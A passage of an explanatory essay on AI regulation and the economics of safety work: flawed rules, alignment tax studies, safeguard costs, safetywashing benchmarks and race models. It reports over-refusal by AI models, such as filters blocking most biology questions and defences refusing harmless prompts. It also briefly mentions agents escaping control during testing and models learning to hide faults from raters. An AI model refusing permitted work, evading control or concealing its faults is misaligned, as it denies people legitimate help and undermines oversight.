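Resilience is difficult in practice because it requires many agencies and local bodies to spend money and work together for years, while a restriction may need only one letter. Kapoor and Narayanan blame this difference for the government's attraction to drastic measures. They accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and that a review before release can give defenders time to prepare. Restriction and resilience are therefore fairly compatible, provided that someone uses that time to repair the hospitals' software.

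Some people support similar policies from the opposite premise. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) rejects the comparison with earlier inventions, but argues that AI's unusual power makes it even more important not to slow defenders.

### Is a flawed rule a useful start?

Toner and Fist make the best argument for passing an imperfect rule. They supported a Carnegie Endowment proposal for a registry of large models, and suggested that developers give it details of their training, test results and security. The office running the registry could be a "seed crystal" for a more capable regulator. Its staff would learn what normal development looks like, and the reported tests could later become the basis for requirements.

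New York's law has had some of this effect. It created work for auditors, and Gerchick and colleagues drew ten recommendations from it. The city agency has also agreed to most of the comptroller's proposals. It will train staff, direct complaints properly and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their software. But employers will still decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

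The copyright clause has improved much more slowly. Every three years, the Copyright Office considers exemptions for people whom the clause prevents from doing something lawful. It refused one for security researchers in 2003 and granted a narrow version in 2006, after the Sony-BMG affair. After 28 years, people are still asking for permission to do harmless things. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* records 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions and sets a deadline of 7 December 2026 for the first comments on new or expanded ones.

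The difference may be partly because copyright owners benefit from a broad clause and can oppose exemptions, whereas nobody gains much from a hotline that misdirects calls. A flaw is harder to fix once an organised group profits from it. Legislators should therefore worry more about a licence that makes its holders rich than about a clumsy reporting form.

Whether a flawed rule is worth passing can depend on how likely officials are to fix it. Suppose a rule does $20 million more harm than good each year. After three years, officials either fix it, so that it produces a net benefit of $50 million a year, or leave it unchanged permanently. Over ten years, the rule is worth passing only if the chance of a fix is above about 41 per cent.

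### Better-designed rules

Legislators can reduce these problems when they draft a law, though each remedy has gaps:

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate the company instead of the model | Outdated thresholds and burdens on small companies | Dangerous models from companies too small to be covered, and duties that miss the target |
| Let regulators update thresholds | Outdated thresholds | Measurements that no longer track danger at any level, and lobbying over each update |
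| Add an expiry date | Any bad rule that would otherwise persist | Harm before the date, and the loss of good rules |
| Set outcome standards | Rules that miss their target | Disasters too rare to measure, and reasons not to look for problems |

Ball and Ramakrishnan favour regulating the company. They suggest, for example, covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general-purpose AI. The law could then address internal models, stolen secrets and sabotage by employees, none of which depends on a model's release. A developer could report new dangers at regular intervals, so officials wouldn't have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

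A company might try to escape the rules by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one. The rival that copied Calder's model is a harder case, because it might spend only $50 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to serious risks from developers behind the frontier. They suggest investing heavily in protecting infrastructure, much the same remedy Narayanan and Kapoor propose.

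Thresholds that regulators can update are useful only if the regulators have enough expertise and independence to choose better ones. No training-compute threshold would solve the problem of a model that becomes dangerous when it uses more compute to produce each answer.

An expiry date makes it easier to justify passing a flawed rule. In the calculation above, if the rule lapsed after three years unless officials had fixed it, a 17 per cent chance of a fix would be enough to justify passing it. But a divided legislature might also let a good rule lapse. The copyright clause has its expiry dates in the wrong place, because the ban is permanent while the exemptions expire. People who have done nothing wrong must therefore keep defending the exemptions.

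Outcome standards would have helped in New York, where an employer can publish evidence that its software is biased, keep using it, and still comply. A regulator of frontier AI can't wait for catastrophes to occur so that it can count them, but it could count smaller failures, such as the more than 80 times that OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing. But fining companies for every failure would give them a reason to monitor their agents less closely. The regulator would do better to penalise failures that a company hid or should have noticed.

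These remedies do little for harmless people whom a rule punishes, because the law itself has to distinguish them from the guilty. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. A law against bypassing AI safeguards could make the same distinction and protect researchers who report what they find.

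## Does safety work help or hinder capability work?

Developers do some safety work without outside pressure because it is profitable. Customers leave if a coding agent deletes their files, so the developer fixes the agent whether or not a law requires it, and has little reason to oppose such a law. Outsiders have limited influence, so they need to know which safety work would happen anyway.

Safety and capability work can help each other and still compete for resources. Economists call two inputs complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable. Brakes and engines are complements because good brakes make a powerful engine more useful and are worth more on a fast car than on a slow one. But an engineer working on the brakes isn't improving the engine, and an AI company faces the same tradeoff when it divides its researchers and chips between safety and capability.

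Capability work seems to get most of the staff and most of the publications. In a March opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) guessed that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Such counts depend on who qualifies as a safety worker, because an engineer who stops an agent from deleting files improves both safety and the product. Counting publications is no easier. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* used a language model to sort research by title, and warns that Google DeepMind's index of papers isn't really comparable with the blog posts on other companies' front pages.

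### How far self-interest goes

Suppose Calder, the invented company, has 100 units of effort to divide between capability and safety. If it spends *s* units on safety, it has 100 − *s* left for capability. Customers trust its model with half their tasks if Calder ignores safety. Each unit of safety adds one percentage point, until they trust the model with everything at 50 units. Calder's revenue is its capability multiplied by the share of tasks:

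revenue = (100 − *s*) × (0.5 + 0.01*s*)

When Calder moves the first unit from capability to safety, it loses about 0.5 in revenue because the model is less capable, and gains about 1 because customers use the model for more. As Calder moves more units, the gain shrinks and the loss grows until they are equal at *s* = 25.

Calder's model also harms people who never bought it, such as the victims of cyberattacks. This harm is 30 − 0.5*s*, in the same units as revenue.

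| Effort on safety | Effort on capability | Tasks customers trust it with | Revenue | Harm to others | Revenue minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 25 | 75 | 75% | 56.25 | 17.5 | 38.75 |
| 50 | 50 | 100% | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Out of self-interest, Calder stops at 25 units, where its revenue peaks, but society would prefer 50. The other 25 would cost Calder 6.25 in revenue and spare other people 12.5 in harm, so Calder won't spend them unless someone forces it to. A fine equal to the harm would be enough if a court could measure the harm and Calder could pay.

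A smaller company would put less effort into safety. With 60 units of effort in total, the same formula gives 5 for safety, and with 50 it gives none, because there is too little capability for the extra trust to multiply. A struggling developer might therefore neglect safety even if its managers cared about it as much as Calder's do.

The example assumes that customers can tell how safe a model is. If they judge by appearances, Calder can earn their trust with measures that barely reduce the harm. Redwood Research had this worry about pressure from poorly informed people.

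### What safety training costs a model

OpenAI's InstructGPT, published in 2022, is the usual example of safety work that also made a model more useful. Its predecessor, GPT-3, often failed to do what people asked. OpenAI had people rank the model's answers, then trained it to give answers like the ones they preferred. Raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Even for the largest version, the extra training took less than 2 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-3.

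InstructGPT also did somewhat worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including translation and reading comprehension. OpenAI called this an alignment tax and removed much of it by mixing in some of the original training data. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later study by Lin and colleagues, who found similar losses from training on human feedback. Merging models reduced the losses most, but a slight loss remained. These losses evidently didn't bother customers, since this kind of training became standard among developers.

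The tax looked larger in models that reason before answering. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that training open models to reason made them better at hard problems but less safe. Training them to refuse harmful requests restored their safety but reduced their reasoning ability. DeepSeek-32B and LIMO lost 15.16 and 14.64 points of accuracy after training on plain refusals. The researchers also tried SafeChain, a set of safety examples that a larger DeepSeek model had generated, because they thought examples closer to a model's own way of reasoning might do less damage. SafeChain still caused a significant loss across three benchmarks.

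A fifteen-point loss is large enough that paying customers would notice. But the researchers taught reasoning first and safety afterwards, and they limited their conclusion to training in that order. A developer with more data could teach both together and might lose much less.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews other attempts to reduce the loss. During safety training, one method freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning. Another study got a better trade-off by using safety examples with shorter chains of reasoning.

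*SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a paper from November, defines the tax as the drop in a model's average reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score does not fall. It proposes to avoid the tax by first teaching the model to reason about safety, then selecting examples of moderate difficulty, and finally rewarding answers that a program can check.

By that definition the tax can never be negative, because a model that reasons better after safety training has a tax of zero. The definition also leaves out any benefit to customers. InstructGPT would count as taxed because it scored worse on a translation test, even though people preferred it to a model more than a hundred times its size.

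### What safeguards cost to run

Some safeguards cost money every time somebody uses the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's original safety classifiers added 23.7 per cent to computing costs and made the model refuse another 0.38 per cent of harmless requests, or about one in 260. The newer version adds roughly 1 per cent to computing costs and refuses about one harmless request in 2,000.

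Anthropic cut the cost of the safeguard by checking conversations in stages. A probe that needs little extra computing reads signals the model already produces, and only suspicious conversations go to a classifier that needs more. If Calder spent $10 million a week on running its model, the older system would cost it about $123 million a year and the newer one about $5 million. At the lower figure, computing costs are a weak reason to leave the safeguard out.

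Other safeguards block far more harmless requests. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a model refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts with no added safeguard, and 39 with an extra instruction that primed it to refuse. The instruction stopped none of the harmful requests. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that one defence could make a Gemma model refuse more than half of the safe prompts in a test, but that results varied widely with the model and the defence. Researchers often pick harmless test prompts that look risky, so ordinary customers would see fewer refusals.

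An average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are most affected. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it blocked almost every question about biology and passed those questions to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. The crude filter therefore helped Anthropic sell the model to programmers sooner, but made it less useful to doctors, students and biologists.

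Those users complained. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the blocking as a running joke and reports that some sessions stopped mid-task. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions. In August, Anthropic retrained the filter and cut the biology blocks by about 85 per cent, but the filter still blocks professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

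In this case customers pushed Anthropic towards a better safeguard, which the company says still catches dangerous requests while inconveniencing fewer people. They would have pushed just as hard if every blocked question had been dangerous to answer, because customers see refusals but not the attacks they prevent. Commercial pressure improves a filter's precision, but companies can't use it to judge when to stop loosening the filter.

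### Which safety work customers reward

Whether a developer does a piece of safety work unforced depends largely on whether its customers notice the result and benefit from it:

| Safety work | What customers notice | Who benefits most | Would developers do it unforced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a model follow instructions and invent fewer facts | Better answers | Customers | Yes |
| Stopping criminals from hijacking an agent | Fewer stolen accounts | Customers | Mostly |
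| Refusing to help with weapons | Some refusals of harmless questions | The public | Partly, for fear of a scandal or a recall |
| Protecting weights from thieves | Nothing | The developer and the public | Partly, because stolen weights help rivals |
| Testing for hidden aims | Nothing, until a model misbehaves | Everyone | Partly |
| Waiting before using a new model for research | Later products | The public | Hardly |

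These are tendencies, and a company can do more than its customers reward. A bank that gives an agent access to its accounts may ask harder questions than someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday. As customers give AI more important work, they might start to reward testing for hidden aims too.

Self-interest has not been enough to make all developers do reasonably well on safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. These companies sell broadly similar products, so customer demand probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Customers also can't see much of what the index grades, and market pressure should be weakest there.

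Investors may reward safety even less than customers do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's securities filing as playing down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company selling shares has an obvious reason to present itself as an ordinary business. Anthropic's later decision to postpone pretraining suggests that the filing may have understated how much its managers would sacrifice for safety.

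### Safety scores that rise without safety work

Developers often publish scores on safety benchmarks as evidence of progress. Outsiders learn little from such a score if it rises whenever a company trains a larger model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens.

The researchers gave 26 chat models ordinary tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined each model's results into one capability score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The score accounted for about 71 per cent of that variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent means the order is the same, and −100 per cent means it is reversed.

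For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. A safety benchmark that correlates more strongly than this with capabilities measures much the same thing as those tests.

| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model knows what people consider wrong | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
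| MT-Bench | It gives helpful answers | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists tricks | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It behaves ethically in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied largely tracked capability. They call it safetywashing when someone presents a capability gain as a safety gain, deliberately or not. A company may do this to look responsible, or a researcher may do it to get a grant reserved for safety.

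The choice of metric can make a more capable model look better calibrated. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70 per cent confidence, about 70 per cent of them are correct. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also penalises wrong answers, so a model can improve its score by answering more questions correctly, even if its calibration stays the same. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for a measure of calibration error alone.

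Ren and colleagues are especially critical of research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Scores on two datasets common in that research, GPQA and QuALITY, had correlations of 77.7 and 88.8 per cent with capability. They conclude that many of the methods are repackaged ways of making models answer questions better. That seems too harsh a judgement of the whole field, because difficult questions can be a reasonable way to test a method of supervision. But their criticism is a good reason to doubt a company that offers a higher GPQA score as proof of safety, and developers now routinely report GPQA as a capability result.

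Companies with the strongest models may also do the most safety training, which could explain the high correlations even if capability isn't causing the better scores. Ren and colleagues partly tested this by looking at base models, which haven't had that training. Among these models, the correlation between TruthfulQA scores and capability was still 69.7 per cent.

A high correlation can also be good news, since it suggests that the problem will shrink as models improve and that researchers can work on something else. The negative correlations are more worrying. More capable models flattered users more and knew more about weapons, so a developer that addressed neither problem would have made both worse as it improved its models.

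Later evidence fits that part of the finding. In the *Safety Tax* experiments, capability training made the same model less safe, an effect that comparing different models can't show. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some complex biology tasks and could significantly help a would-be attacker. But the 2024 models are now old, and a benchmark that tracked capability then may no longer do so. Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking the correlations as training methods change.

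### Can the alignment tax be negative?

Some AI safety researchers hope to find techniques with a negative alignment tax, which make a model both safer and more useful. Companies are under strong commercial pressure to build more capable AI, so the least careful of them will skip any safeguard that slows them down. But even a company that cared nothing about safety would adopt a safeguard that improved its product. If companies needed a technique to stay competitive, it would spread without a regulator requiring it.

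Those who think safety work helps capability work point to human feedback, which made models both more polite and easier to sell. They also cite reasoning models that check a request against written rules before answering, which improved at both resisting jailbreaks and solving problems. A company that sells a research assistant to scientists also has a commercial incentive to make its answers verifiable, because its customers will pay for answers they can check.

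Critics reply that human feedback trains a model both to do what people ask, which makes it more valuable, and to refuse some requests, which makes it less valuable to the people who make them. A developer could do only the first kind of training by telling raters to reward helpfulness and ignore harm. On this view, training a model to refuse still lowers its value, but the larger gain from the rest of the training hides the loss.

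They also object that a safety technique has to compete with other uses of the same money. If spending $10 million on the technique improves a model by two points, and spending the same sum on better data would have improved it by five, the developer ends up with a model three points worse than it could have had.

A more basic criticism is that a product's usefulness is weak evidence that the most powerful systems will be safe. Raters can only mark down behaviour they recognise as bad, so human feedback may teach a model to hide its faults. If that feedback also makes the model more profitable, the company will build more models like it. Safety work could improve today's products on average while the easiest way to build a very powerful AI remained unsafe.

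Some trade-offs between safety and capability seem unavoidable. Some testing helps engineers understand their model, but further testing takes time they would rather spend on the next one. An agent works more slowly if it must ask a person before every important step. Removing an agent's internet access limits both the damage it can do and the work it can do.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. In the Calder example, spending 50 units on safety yields the same revenue as spending nothing, so the average tax is zero. But the first 25 units raise revenue and the next 25 lower it. A regulator deciding whether to demand more safety should look at the cost of the next unit, which can be high even at a company that has profited from safety so far.

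### What competition does to safety

Calder's example leaves out rival developers. Economists and political scientists have studied competition between developers using race models, in which several developers compete for a prize and each can gain an advantage by neglecting safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, used such a model to ask what happens when computing power becomes cheaper.

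Each company in their model buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its performance *p* and safety *S* are

*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*

*S* = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* ÷ *p*^*θ*

where *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the amounts of computing power it spends on each. *A* and *B* measure how productive the company is, and *α* and *β* how quickly more spending brings results. *S* is the odds that the company avoids a disaster, so *S* = 9 means nine chances in ten. A company's chance of winning the race is its share of everyone's total performance. The winner gets the prize only if there is no disaster, and a disaster costs every company something.

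The exponent *θ* represents the safety tax. If it is positive, a more powerful system is harder to make safe. If it is negative, performance and safety rise together, as they might with self-driving cars that nobody will buy until they both drive well and are safe.

Cheaper computing power makes identical companies less safe when *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*, and safer when it is smaller. For example, if *α* and *β* are both 0.5, a company with a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster might respond to lower prices by buying four times as much computing power for both performance and safety. Its performance would double. If *θ* is 1.5, its chance of avoiding disaster would fall to about 86 per cent, and it would have needed eight times its original computing power for safety to stay at 90. If *θ* is 0.5, the chance would rise to about 93 per cent.

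Nobody knows the value of *θ*, which probably differs between risks. It may well be negative for following instructions, but it looks positive for help with biological weapons. Stronger models contain more information worth withholding, and Anthropic had to block nearly all biology topics to release its best model on time.

Jensen and colleagues also asked whom an outsider should help. Giving one company an enormous subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can hardly compete and it can be careful without losing its lead. A modest subsidy can increase the overall risk, and often does when the recipient is only somewhat more careful than its rivals, because they may take more risks to keep up. Investing in the most responsible developer may therefore fail to make AI safer unless that developer gets very far ahead.

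These results come from computer calculations at many combinations of values and aren't presented as mathematical proofs. The modeled companies choose once, care about safety only because it protects their winnings, and can't leave the race or agree to slow down. Real managers aren't limited in these ways, as Anthropic's postponement shows.

Other race models they review include different remedies. In one, a laggard leaves the race in exchange for some of the leader's technology. In another, making each company's capabilities public usually reduces risk, except when the race is very fierce and skimping on safety almost guarantees a win. That exception supports Charnock and colleagues' suggestion to let developers give some figures on internal AI use only to regulators.

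### When cheaper safety leads to more risk

A company may respond to better safety techniques by taking more risk. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a company that believes safety is cheap thinks it needs to invest less in it. If the belief is wrong, the company is reckless, but even a correct belief can increase the danger.

Suppose Calder can release a modest, a strong or an extreme model. A disaster would cost Calder $2 billion in lost business and damages, so it subtracts the expected loss from its profit. Then researchers discover a technique that halves the chance of disaster for every model, at no cost.

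| Model | Profit without a disaster | Chance of disaster before | Expected profit before | Chance of disaster after | Expected profit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | $100 million | 1% | $80 million | 0.5% | $90 million |
| Strong | $160 million | 3% | $100 million | 1.5% | $130 million |
| Extreme | $220 million | 8% | $60 million | 4% | $140 million |

Before the discovery, Calder chooses the strong model, which has a 3 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Afterwards it chooses the extreme model, which has a 4 per cent chance even with the new technique. The technique makes every model safer, but the overall risk rises because Calder switches to a more dangerous one. Calder benefits, but if a disaster would also cost other people $50 billion, their expected loss grows from $1.5 billion to $2 billion.

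Economists call this risk compensation. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, and that this cancelled out the benefit. Later research mostly found that seat belts save lives, so compensation is often only partial. An AI developer might compensate more than a driver, because a driver who crashes bears much of the harm, while most victims of an AI disaster would be people outside the company.

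Outside constraint changes the result. If officials ban any model with more than a 3 per cent chance of disaster, Calder can't release the extreme model and stays with the strong one, which now has a 1.5 per cent chance. The public then gets the whole benefit of the research. A limit on danger works better here than a rule requiring Calder to use the new technique, because Calder would comply with that rule and still release the extreme model. As with other outcome standards, though, officials would struggle to measure the danger.

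### Does safety work speed up AI?

Safety work that makes models more useful can bring in money to build stronger ones. Training on human feedback helped turn a model that few people could use into ChatGPT, whose success drew vast investment into the industry. Developers would probably have found another way to make models follow instructions, but perhaps not as soon.

In the Calder example, outside pressure speeds up capability work only under fairly narrow conditions. Suppose Calder underestimates how much its customers value safety and puts only 10 units of effort into it. Campaigners then persuade it to raise that to 25. Its revenue rises from 54 to 56.25, but its effort on capability falls from 90 units to 75. To restore that effort, Calder would need investors to fund almost seven new units of effort for each extra unit of revenue.

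That isn't absurd in an industry where investors are paying for future growth. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has raised $141 billion, while its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was $3.9 billion. Pressuring Calder to go beyond 25 units carries no such danger, because its revenue and capability effort both fall.

The effect could be stronger inside the company. Better monitoring lets managers trust more tasks to the thousands of AI agents working on the next model, so it may speed up AI research even if customers never hear of it. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without doing so. A company with that plan has a strong commercial reason to develop better monitoring.

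Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how faster progress affects the total risk. Suppose each new generation of models has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and developers would produce six generations in three years. The total risk is then about 11.4 per cent. If better monitoring cuts the risk to 1.5 per cent per generation but lets developers produce nine generations in the same three years, the total risk rises to about 12.7 per cent. The monitoring has then made those three years more dangerous, even though each generation is safer.

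The answer changes if developers will eventually build the same six generations regardless, because the total risk then falls to 8.7 per cent and only the dates change. People who expect extra time to produce better laws and science should therefore worry more about acceleration than people who think developers would reach the same models anyway. The worry also applies much less to some safety measures. Protecting a model's weights from theft, for example, gives the company almost no help in building the next model, and may slow down researchers who want easier access to the weights.
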